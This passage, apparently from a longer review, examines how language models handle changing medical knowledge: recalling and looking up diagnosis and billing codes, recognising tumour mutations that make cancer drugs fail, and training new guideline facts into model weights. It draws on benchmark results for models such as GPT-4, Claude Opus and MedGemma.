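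GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, then judged whether statements with the old or the new information were accurate. Without search, it was right on 55.7% of the statements it gave a verdict on, little better than a coin toss. With its own web search, it was right on 97.5%. Walters and colleagues give these figures only for all subjects together, so the model's accuracy on drug labels cannot be determined from them.

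Drug labels may be harder than the average suggests. Search engines show a snippet of a few lines under each result, and models often answer from the snippets without opening a page, as Luna did in 53.6% of its searches. In a fixed set of results from the Brave search engine, the snippets contained the current club for 34 of 47 athletes who had changed teams, but the new clause for only 5 of 62 drug labels. For nearly all the label changes, a model has to open the document and read a long section to find the answer. A new drug could be easier to search for, since its name appears only in recent documents, but nobody seems to have measured this.

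### Later models and ageing answer keys

Huang and colleagues provide partial evidence on later models. In their test, SEER-Bench, models must identify the stage of each cancer in 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. The stage describes how far the cancer has spread and largely determines the treatment. Clinical experts checked the cases against current guidelines. Without documents or special training, Claude Opus 4.6 staged 67.3% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%.

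These scores are low for such strong models and not far above Qwen3-4B's 57.6%. Training on guideline updates raised Qwen3-4B's score to 64.8%. The scores do not show how many of the errors come from outdated rules, because staging also requires combining several findings correctly, and SEER-Bench does not pair each current answer with the one it replaced.

The same study found that tests can also go out of date. In MedGUIDE, a set of guideline questions from 2025, most of the answer key for the most common type of lung cancer no longer matches current guidance. GPT-5.4's answers matched 82.1% of that key and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched 85.1%, which could mean that both still answer from the older guidelines. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the updates, its score on these questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on SEER-Bench's lung cancer cases, which follow the current rules, rose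 from 44.8% to 58.4%.

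## Assigning diagnosis and billing codes

Doctors describe a patient's condition in sentences, but insurers, researchers and health agencies mostly work with codes. In the United States, a diagnosis gets a code from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. A procedure or other service gets one from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list that the American Medical Association maintains. To assign a code, a model has to produce the exact string of characters that stands for a disease or procedure.

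### Two long lists of strings

ICD-10-CM contains about 70,000 codes. Each starts with a letter that stands for a broad group of conditions, and the first three characters identify a category. Up to four more characters add details such as the cause, the stage or the side of the body. CPT has more than 10,000 codes, each five characters long.

Both lists change regularly. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, replaces the diagnosis file every April and October. The October 2026 edition added 190 codes, deleted 30 and revised four, according to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* (ACDIS, 2026), a notice from an association of hospital documentation specialists. For 2027, the AMA has announced 299 new CPT codes, 74 revisions and 80 deletions. The October changes affect about 0.3% of diagnosis codes, so outdated knowledge can explain only a small part of the errors described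 below.

The main difficulty is producing the exact code. A model cannot work out the last digits of a code such as E11.22, for diabetic kidney disease, from what it knows about the condition, and many codes rarely appear outside the code lists. Tokenization makes the task harder because it splits codes into chunks that don't match the levels of the classification.

### What GPT-4 could recall

The best-known test of this recall is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected the codes that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, had used over 12 months, including codes from ICD-9-CM, the edition that US hospitals used until 2015. In December 2023 they gave each model the standard description of one code at a time and asked for the code. The task did not involve reading a patient's note or judging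 which conditions mattered.

GPT-4 did best, with these results:

| Code system | Codes tested | Exact match | Exact match on 200 codes, chosen to favour common ones | Wrong answers that were invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 7,697 | 45.9% | 78.5% | 2.9% |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 33.9% | 75.5% | 18.5% |
| CPT | 3,673 | 49.8% | 83.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-3.5 matched 18.2% of the ICD-10-CM codes, Gemini Pro 4.8% and Llama 2 70B 1.5%. Models did much better on common codes than on all codes, which suggests that recall depends on how often a code appears in training text, as it does for other medical facts.

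About one in eight of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers was a nonexistent code. Most of its wrong answers were real codes for something else, and some were headings too vague for billing. About 86% of the wrong codes shared a run of at least three characters with the right one, so GPT-4 often found the right category but got the ending wrong. Two physicians reviewed the 46 wrong ICD-10-CM answers in the smaller sample and judged that five meant the same as the right code and six were correct but more general.

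Other errors are harder to explain. For nearly all the models, the wrong CPT code repeated most often was 84120, which is for a urine test for substances called porphyrins. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern behind such repeats. For some descriptions, no change to the prompt produced the right code.

Later models recall common codes much better. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the official descriptions of one to five codes at a time. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 81.1 for codes that appear in a large set of hospital records and 43.8 for codes drawn from all of ICD-10-CM.

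Some of the errors may be in the answer key. Cohen and colleagues give M54.50 in place of the key's M54.5 as an example of a near miss. Both codes mean low back pain, but of the two, only M54.50 has been valid for US billing since October 2021.

### Looking the code up

Professional coders do not rely on memory either. As *Code Like Humans* (2025) points out, they start from the classification's alphabetical index, which leads from clinical terms and their synonyms to codes. A retrieval system can work in much the same way:

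1. The model reads the note and describes the diagnosis in plain words.
2. A search program compares this description with those in the official list, usually by means of embeddings, and returns perhaps ten candidates with their codes.
3. The model chooses the candidate that fits best and copies its code.

With retrieval, the model chooses from a list of candidate codes instead of recalling one from memory. Software can reject any answer that is not among the candidates, which rules out invented codes. When the code list changes, the hospital can load a new file. To save money, *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) has a smaller trained model propose ten candidate categories and calls the large model only when it is likely to help.

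Suppose a note reads: "Hypertension. Stage 3b chronic kidney disease. Blood pressure today 152/94." The model describes the problem as "hypertension with stage 3b chronic kidney disease", and the search returns the correct code along with three neighbouring codes.

| Code | Official description | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| R03.0 | Elevated blood-pressure reading, without diagnosis of hypertension | No, because the doctor has diagnosed hypertension |
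| I10 | Essential (primary) hypertension | It matches the note, but a coding rule excludes it |
| I12.0 | Hypertensive chronic kidney disease with stage 5 chronic kidney disease or end stage renal disease | No, because the disease is at stage 3b |
| I12.9 | Hypertensive chronic kidney disease with stage 1 through stage 4 chronic kidney disease, or unspecified chronic kidney disease | Yes |

The code descriptions are enough to rule out R03.0 and I12.0, but not to choose between I10 and I12.9, because the note doesn't mention a connection between the hypertension and the kidney disease. Under the official coding guidelines, coders must assume a connection unless the doctor rules one out, so I12.9 is correct. The guidelines also require a second code, N18.32, for the stage of the kidney disease, which a system that looks for a single best match would omit.

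### Coding with and without the lookup

Lookup works well when the system needs one code for one condition. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a 2025 test of nine models on 500 emergency visits. Each model wrote a description of the primary diagnosis and received ten similar descriptions from more than a million hospital records, along with how often each had occurred. It then chose a description and its code. Emergency physicians and two other AI systems judged the codes without knowing their source. Models did better with the lookup than without it, and in many cases their codes were judged better than the physicians'. Even small open models did well. The test covered only the primary diagnoses of patients sent home from the emergency department. Searching past records, unlike searching the official code list, could also repeat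 the hospital's coding mistakes.

Sarvari and colleagues (2025) found that searching over codes significantly improved recall for detailed codes, compared with a model that answered directly. For broad categories, the two methods performed almost identically, at 32.60% and 32.58%. This is consistent with the models already being able to find the category and lacking only the code's exact ending.

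Many models also do well at choosing codes from a list. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 out of 1 when they picked codes from search results for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. However, the codes came from a much smaller classification for primary care, and the models did not have to find the expressions in a patient's note.

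On whole visits and notes the advantage can disappear. Cohen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 on its own with a version that looks codes up in an index of descriptions:

| Input | F1 without lookup | F1 with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Official descriptions, from all of ICD-10-CM | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Official descriptions, only codes found in hospital records | 81.1 | 93.1 |
| Simulated doctor's visits | 43.9 | 35.6 |
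| Hospital discharge notes | 41.9 | 36.9 |
| Real primary-care visits | 31.4 | 20.7 |

The lookup helped when the input named each diagnosis in the official wording, and it hurt everywhere else. This is probably because a long note mentions many conditions that do not need a code, and the search finds a plausible match for each. *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge* (Gan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Oracle, similarly reports that in early trials, adding codes from a search barely increased the number of correct codes found but brought in many irrelevant ones.

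Fine-tuning a model on the list of codes has the same problem. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* fine-tuned models on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, which raised the exact match rate from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, the rate was 69.2%, even after further training on variations in wording.

### Reading the note and applying the rules

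Cohen and colleagues also gave the model the official descriptions of the codes that clinics had billed for the real primary-care visits, and its score rose from 31.4 to 88.2. This suggests that, for these mostly common conditions, the model lost about 12 points in turning descriptions into codes and about 57 in working out what to code.

Some of that is due to the model's input, which was a transcript of the conversation. A doctor may never say an examination finding aloud or repeat a diagnosis that is already in the patient's record. When the model could ask up to five questions of a simulated clinician who knew the answers, its score rose to 44.3. The useful questions were often the harder ones, such as which side of the body was affected or which subtype the patient had, so a real doctor would have to spend time answering them.

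Gan and colleagues tested coding on whole hospital notes and gave the model the coding rules as well as the official list of codes. In their system, the model first proposes codes. The system then checks them against the list, including its notes on which codes exclude or require one another, and then against a summary of the relevant guidelines. With GPT-4.1, the F1 score rose from 41 to 47 after the check against the list and to 51 after the check against the guidelines. All of the gain came from removing or replacing wrong codes, because the system found no more of the correct codes than before. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its codes from memory, its score stayed at 41.

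In a sample of 20 notes, 23 of the 24 symptom codes that GPT-4.1 proposed were wrong because a more specific diagnosis already covered the symptom. The check against the list removed 43 codes, 39 of them correctly. The other four were for real conditions that the note mentioned only briefly, such as type 2 diabetes and depression. At the final step, the model correctly replaced the hypertension code I10 with I12.9 for a patient who also had chronic kidney disease, but only two of the ten codes it added were right. It had a relevant guideline for every mistake at that step, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

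With GPT-5, the full system scored 56 on notes that a certified coder had recoded under the 2025 guidelines. PLM-ICD, an older and much smaller neural network trained on hospital notes, scored 48. The test set has only 61 patient stays, and one coder's judgement is an uncertain standard. Gan and colleagues cite research in which two coders' lists for the same patient shared only 31% to 53% of their codes. A score of 56 is therefore less worrying than it seems, but it is still too low for a hospital to send out the codes unchecked.

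### What a wrong code costs

An insurer may refuse to pay a claim with an invalid code. *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (Physicians Practice, 2026) warns that CMS allows no grace period for its October changes, so claims with a deleted code fail from the first day. For example, three codes that require a side have replaced the usual code for the most common cause of heel pain. A model that gives the old code it learned in training will cause a denial, and so will a model with the new list if the doctor didn't record which heel hurts.

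The order of the codes also matters, because US hospitals must list the principal diagnosis first to be paid. In Germany, procedure codes largely determine what a hospital earns from each case, according to *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025).

An invented code is probably less dangerous than a valid code for the wrong condition, because billing software can check whether a code exists. A valid but wrong code can pass that check and stay in the patient's record, where it may mislead the next doctor or put the patient in the wrong research group. In one note that Gan and colleagues examined, the model added the code for renal agenesis, in which a kidney never forms, to the record of a patient with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined.

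*Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* estimates that human coding has error rates of up to 20%, so it is not a safe baseline. Mount Sinai proposes using its lookup system to suggest codes to staff and flag likely errors before bills go out. It has not received approval to use the system for the billing itself.

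## Choosing a cancer drug for a tumour with a resistance mutation

Many newer cancer drugs work only in tumours with a particular genetic change, and a different change in the same gene can make the drug useless. Choosing drugs according to a tumour's genetic changes is called precision oncology. For difficult cases, a hospital may convene a molecular tumour board, in which oncologists, pathologists, pharmacists and other specialists review the tumour's genetic findings and agree on a treatment. These boards take a lot of expert time, so researchers have proposed using language models to assist them.

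### How a mutation can defeat a drug

In chronic myeloid leukaemia, an abnormal form of the enzyme ABL1 makes blood cells keep dividing. The drug imatinib blocks the enzyme by binding in a pocket in it. In the variant T315I, the amino acid isoleucine replaces threonine at position 315. Isoleucine is bulkier and cannot form a bond that imatinib relies on, so the drug no longer fits and the enzyme keeps working. Chemists designed a later drug, ponatinib, to bind despite this change.

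Resistance can also arise outside the drug's target. Some bowel cancer drugs block EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that passes on growth signals. A mutation in KRAS, a protein further along the same pathway, can keep the signal going even when the receptor is blocked.

Other mutations make a tumour sensitive to a drug. Lung tumours with the EGFR variant L858R depend on the overactive receptor and often shrink when a drug blocks it. Choosing a drug can therefore require knowing the exact variant and the type of cancer as well as the gene.

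### What the CIViC database records

CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is a free public database. Contributors add entries from published research, and expert editors check them. *CIViCdb 2022* reports that the database covers more than 3,200 variants in over 470 genes, drawn from more than 3,100 publications.

Each entry, or evidence item, summarises a finding from one publication. CIViC's *Evidence Items* page lists the required fields, which include the variant, the disease, a written evidence statement and, for evidence about treatment, the drug. An item on T315I could list chronic myeloid leukaemia as the disease, imatinib as the drug and "resistance" as the variant's significance. Another field records whether the publication supports or refutes that claim.

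Each item also has a level, which is A for validated findings, B for clinical studies, C for case reports, D for laboratory experiments and E for indirect inference. According to CIViC's *Evidence Level* page, a B-level item typically needs more than five patients. A single item may therefore rest on a large trial or on a few dishes of cells, and it does not show whether other researchers agree.

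### Testing models on resistance

In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) tested whether models recommend drugs that will fail according to curated evidence. They took 1,464 resistance cases from CIViC and four similar databases. Their main results come from CIViC's 312 resistance cases and 418 sensitivity cases. In a sensitivity case, there is evidence that the variant makes the tumour respond to the drug.

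A program that turns database entries into test cases by reading only the structured fields can mark ponatinib as wrong for T315I and olaparib as wrong for BRCA1 mutations, although the drugs treat cancers with these mutations. The text behind the olaparib entry is about secondary BRCA1 mutations, which may cause resistance. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore dropped resistance entries that named no particular variant or had qualifiers such as "secondary" or "acquired". This hardly affected CIViC but removed most of the resistance entries from one of the other databases. A retrieval system that searches such a database could make the same mistake.

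Each question describes a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer, names the variant and a drug the tumour board is considering, and asks whether the drug is clinically actionable for that variant. The model answers "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". The first two count as endorsements.

A high endorsement rate can mean that a model misses resistance, or simply that it agrees with most proposals. Ashrafi and Daneshjou separated the two by comparing cases with the same gene and the same level of evidence:

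$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(S_c - R_c)}{\sum_c n_c}$$

The sum runs over groups *c* of such cases. *S<sub>c</sub>* and *R<sub>c</sub>* are the percentages of sensitivity and resistance cases in the group that the model endorsed, and *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of resistance cases. Suppose a model endorsed 80% of sensitivity cases and 50% of resistance cases in a group with 30 resistance cases, and 70% and 80% respectively in a group with 10 resistance cases. Its score would be (30 × 30 − 10 × 10) / 40, or 20 points.

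| Model | Resistance cases: strongly recommended | Resistance cases: endorsed | Sensitivity cases: endorsed | Matched difference (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.5% | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.9% | 21.8% | 68.2% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.8% | 29.5% | 69.4% | 35.9 |
| o4-mini | 13.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 44.6% | 79.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 35.3% | 71.1% | 21.8 |
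| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4% | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 26.3% | 34.6% | 58.9% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.2% | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed nearly every drug, with no sign that the variant affected its answers. The difference was also within the margin of error for GPT-4o mini and MedGemma. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at telling resistance from sensitivity, but it gave twice as many strong recommendations for drugs that should fail. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

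Four of the models also answered each question three times with some randomness, and each gave consistent answers on only 76% to 89% of the resistance cases.

The ranking in the table is exploratory because Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose the matched difference after seeing the results of their preregistered analysis. That analysis covered strong recommendations in half of the genes, and the effect was significant for only three of nine models.

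### How firm the answer key is

OncoKB, another curated cancer database, included assessments of 175 of the 312 resistance cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. On those 41, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each endorsed at most one drug, so the best models can evidently recognise the well-established exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse, strongly recommending the drug in 16 of the 41.

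Almost half of CIViC's resistance cases rest on laboratory experiments alone. The gap between how often Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in sensitivity cases and in resistance cases was 60 percentage points when the evidence came from clinical studies, 51 when it came from case reports and 21 when it came from laboratory work. Some of the errors in the table are therefore disagreements with a single laboratory paper, which an oncologist might also discount. No clinicians answered the same questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

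### Why a model might miss the exception

Training text mentions ABL1 and imatinib together very often, but only a small part of that text concerns T315I. Even a paper about resistance contains both names, so training on it may strengthen the model's link between the gene and the drug as well as its knowledge of the exception. Some databases have the same weakness. *A showcase study on personalized in silico drug response prediction* notes that DGIdb, a large list of links between genes and drugs, does not record whether a mutation causes sensitivity or resistance. The study added CIViC to supply that information for individual variants.

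MedGemma's results fit this explanation. It scored 23.0 points when Ashrafi and Daneshjou matched cases only by level of evidence, and 4.1 when they also matched cases by gene. It had apparently learned which genes have useful drugs, but not which variants of those genes make tumours resistant to those drugs.

Yet when a separate question directly asked seven models whether the variant was associated with resistance to the drug, they said yes for 63.5% to 88.5% of the resistance cases. GPT-4o mini said yes most often and still endorsed the drug in 78.3% of those cases, whereas Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.9%. GPT-4o mini seems to know about the resistance but fail to use that knowledge. However, the researchers asked the question only about resistance cases, so a model that agrees with any suggestion would also have said yes.

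Reminding the models that they had answered "yes" cut endorsements in those cases to between 0% and 3.5%. But falsely telling them that they had answered "no" raised endorsements above the original level in all seven, so the reminder probably worked because models follow the conclusion they are given.

### With the contradicting evidence in the prompt

Ashrafi and Daneshjou then repeated the CIViC test, adding only the relevant evidence statement to the prompt, under the label "Retrieved literature context". For a resistance case, this was the statement that the drug should fail.

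Any improvement could also occur because extra text of any kind makes a model more cautious. To check this, the researchers reran the resistance cases with a different statement, about sensitivity to a drug in another variant of the same gene. The table gives the share of resistance cases in which each model endorsed the drug.

| Model | No evidence | Sensitivity statement | Resistance statement | Strongly recommended despite resistance statement |
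|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4% | 70.8% | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 52.6% | 18.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 44.6% | 17.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 30.8% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Every model did better with the right statement, and the weakest improved most. But the models still endorsed 6.1% to 23.1% of the drugs when given the contradicting evidence. GPT-5, tested later, endorsed 15.1%.

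Depending on the model, between 63% and 98% of the remaining endorsements were only "consider", and strong recommendations fell to between 0.3% and 3.5% of all resistance cases. "Consider" can be reasonable when the evidence against a drug is a single laboratory experiment, for instance if the patient could take the drug in a trial. It is harder to defend when clinical studies have shown resistance.

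When the sensitivity cases came with their own supporting statements, endorsements rose for six of the seven models, so the models had not simply become more negative. GPT-4o mini rose from 86.8% to 98.8%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from about 69% to 68%.

The resistance statement lowered endorsements much more than the sensitivity statement did for five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the statement's content clearly affected their answers. For o4-mini, the two statements had similar effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed slightly fewer drugs with the sensitivity statement than with the resistance statement, so its answers seem to have depended more on the presence of evidence than on the content of that evidence. It may have treated the patient's own variant as lacking support because the statement concerned a different one.

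Claude Haiku 4.5's result is the most worrying for retrieval, because evidence about a different variant made the model more likely to endorse a drug that should fail. A search for a well-known gene could easily return such evidence, since sensitising variants tend to be the best known.

### From supplied evidence to a working system

Ashrafi and Daneshjou distinguish three requirements for safe use: the model must use resistance evidence when it receives it, the system must find that evidence reliably, and the assembled system must avoid unsafe recommendations. Their experiment tests only the first, because they found the evidence themselves.

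The supplied statement came from the same CIViC entry that determined the correct answer, so it was close to an answer key. The results are therefore an approximate upper bound for retrieval from CIViC with these models and this prompt. A real search might miss the entry, or return it along with several about other variants. Better retrieval alone would not remove the errors that models made even with the statement supplied. Similarly, models given a revised guideline still left out some of its conditions.

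The bound is not strict. A system could also retrieve a treatment guideline or a second study that confirms the resistance, and these might influence a model's answer more than one CIViC statement would.

### Systems that find the evidence themselves

In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) connected a model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a curated database of targeted drugs. The system reached up to 95% accuracy on synthetic questions and 93% on questions from practising oncologists. Dougherty reports in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant* that GPT-4o alone scored 85.9% to 89.3%, depending on the prompt. When no approved drug existed, the system sometimes invented one. The researchers reduced this by making the model's output less random.

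An earlier version of the study, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, found a much larger benefit. The model scored 54–69% alone, 73–85% with an unstructured version of the database, and 91–99% with a structured one. The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline differs so much between the two versions of the study, but the format of the database clearly mattered. The task was to match patients with approved drugs, so a high score does not show that a system would notice a resistance mutation.

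Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, came closer to testing an assembled system. They gave GPT-4 access to OncoKB, PubMed, Google, about 6,800 medical documents and programs that analyse scans and tissue slides. On 20 simulated patients, the full system covered 87.2% of the 109 points experts expected in the answers, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Much of this gain probably came from the image programs, since GPT-4 alone often lacked the information to tell whether a tumour had grown. The system made 56 of the 64 tool calls it needed. Experts judged 16 of its 245 paragraphs wrong and another six harmful.

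In *MTBBench* (2025), a set of simulated tumour board tasks, access to PubMed and the drug database DrugBank generally improved performance only modestly on cases that follow a patient over time.

Retrieval lowered accuracy in *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which had models check proposed treatments for 500 fictional lung cancer patients. The models labelled each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking information. "Partially supported" meant the drug suited the mutation but needed an oncologist's review, for example because the patient was very ill. With retrieval, the prompt also contained the top five CIViC records.

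| Model | All labels correct | Unsupported drugs labelled "supported" | Supported drugs labelled correctly (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 69.4% | 2.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini with CIViC records | 52.4% | 0.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o alone | 67.6% | 1.7% | 77% |
| GPT-4o with CIViC records | 60.8% | 1.1% | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy for all cases and for each type of error. With the records, GPT-4o mini made four fewer false approvals, but it also labelled about 80 fewer sound proposals "supported". In the supplied-evidence experiment, by contrast, both of these models endorsed more of the right drugs. The search may explain the difference, because five records about a gene might not include one about the patient's variant and the proposed drug. This task also gave the models more ways to reject or qualify a sound proposal.

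A rule-based program that checked the same cases against a database, without a language model, got 91.2% right and approved no unsupported drugs. This is not an independent comparison, because the program's designers also built the test, and its rules and the answer key share a design. When the designers removed five of the 15 mutation profiles from the database, the program got only 47.9% of the affected cases right, mainly because it labelled supported drugs as lacking information.

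## Training new medical knowledge into a model

A search can miss the right document, and a model can misuse a document the search finds. Knowledge injection removes the search step by adding the knowledge to the model's weights in advance. It is still unclear whether the model can then use that knowledge in cases absent from the training examples.

### Three ways to change the weights

Continued pretraining produced Meditron, an early medical model. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 48.1 billion tokens. The text came from about 5 million full papers, 16 million abstracts, 46,000 clinical guidelines and a little general material. Training lowers the same quantity as in the first round:

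$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and *x<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t*. The sum falls as the model gives the actual text a higher probability. One pass takes about two weeks on 128 processors at the speed Hernández Cano and colleagues report for their larger model. Guidelines made up only about 0.2% of the tokens, so papers describing older practice could easily outweigh a revised recommendation.

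Supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs uses the same formula but sums only over the answer's tokens. For example, the US minimum age for pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug, has fallen from 18 to 6. If a model asked for the minimum age gives "6" a probability of 2%, the loss for that token is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Once training has raised the probability to 95%, the loss is 0.05, and further training on the pair would barely change the model.

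Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but many medical studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes each original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*. For a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix and thin matrices whose shorter sides are 128, LoRA trains about 655,000 numbers instead of 6.6 million.

Knowledge editing often targets the MLP layers, where a matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which represents the subject of a sentence, into a vector *v* that helps determine what the model writes about that subject. An editing method such as AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

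$$(W+\Delta)\,k_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta K_0 \approx 0$$

The left-hand condition makes the model produce the new fact. The right-hand condition keeps the model's output the same for a sample of other subjects, whose vectors form the columns of *K*<sub>0</sub>.

### Forgetting, and facts tied to their wording

The same weights store many facts. The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the new examples, so it doesn't penalize changes that improve performance on them but damage answers elsewhere. A common precaution is replay, which mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the new data. Hernández Cano and colleagues made general text 1% of their mixture for this reason.

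The loss also measures only how well the model predicts the answer after the prompts used in training. A model can lower the loss by learning to output the token "6" after one question about pitolisant, without becoming any more likely to suggest the drug for a 7-year-old with narcolepsy. Ordinary training text states a well-known fact in many wordings and includes passages that draw conclusions from it, while repeating a single question twenty times provides neither.

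In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the extent of this problem by training five models through the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. For medicine, they collected 125 guideline changes, trained each model on 50 that it did not already follow, and tested it on short patient cases about the same changes. Across all subjects, the models correctly answered 37% of the altered questions about new facts and 19% of those about updated facts in medicine and computer code.

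Those averages include two Gemini models that learned almost nothing, so they understate the OpenAI models' performance. The OpenAI models reproduced new question-and-answer pairs almost perfectly. But after learning that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, for example, a model often failed to answer correctly when asked whether that person weighed over 150. The largest gain on such yes-or-no questions was GPT-4o mini's, from 38% to 45%, which is still no better than guessing. No model improved at comparing two people.

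### Medical models and the models they came from

Early results were promising, with the smaller Meditron model averaging 5% above the Llama 2 model of the same size without any fine-tuning. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) then compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same public literature.

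Training on more structured guidance did not help much either. *MedGUIDE* (2025) describes further training on 55 decision trees from National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guidelines. Most models improved only marginally on questions about those guidelines. Meditron-7B nearly doubled its score, but from a low starting score.

### MedGemma

Google's MedGemma, an open medical version of its Gemma 3 models, has done better. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. They continued the pretraining on a mixture of about 12% medical material and the rest general data, almost the reverse of Meditron's proportions. The medical material was images paired with text. They added no medical text on its own because Gemma's original training data was already broad and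 very large.

Most of MedGemma's additional text training used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model answered questions from medical examinations and from the public, along with about 200,000 synthetic questions. MedGemma learned from the larger model's answers and from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, used medical images. The text-only 27B version had no continued pretraining, because early experiments gave better text results without it.

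In the table below, the general scores come from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and the others from the later paper. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 45.7 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 72.4 |
| MedXpertQA, text (harder medical questions) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
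| College biology | 77.8 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 96.5 |
| MMLU Pro (general) | 43.6 | 39.1 | 67.5 | 60.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (general) | 54.5 | 55.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |

MedGemma's gains on MedQA and MedMCQA are large, but it was trained on other questions from the same two collections. MedXpertQA is a fairer test because its questions were not used in development. The smaller model gained only 2.6 points on it. The 27B model gained 10, but it also used extra computation when answering, which may account for some of the difference.

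Sellergren and colleagues call the losses on general tests minor, which understates a 7.3-point fall on MMLU Pro. The smaller model also lost seven points on college biology, a subject related to medicine.

The gains on images are much larger. MedGemma 4B graded eye disease from retinal photographs with 64.9% accuracy, against 14.4% for Gemma. Physicians judged 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's written answers to open questions inaccurate, compared with 18.5% of Gemma's.

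MedGemma's main advantage over frontier models is cost. The 4B version was 500 times cheaper to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A hospital can also run it on its own computers and keep the same version for years. However, OpenAI's o3 was far more accurate on the hard questions in MedXpertQA, at 54.6%. Developers now build on a later version, MedGemma 1.5, which *MedJev* (2026) lists as the base of two other medical models.

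Medical training did not keep MedGemma fully up to date. In an example from its technical report, the 27B model recommended osimertinib for advanced lung cancer with the EGFR variant L858R. The oncologist who reviewed the answer accepted the choice but noted that newer combinations had outperformed osimertinib alone.

### Medical and general models on HIV

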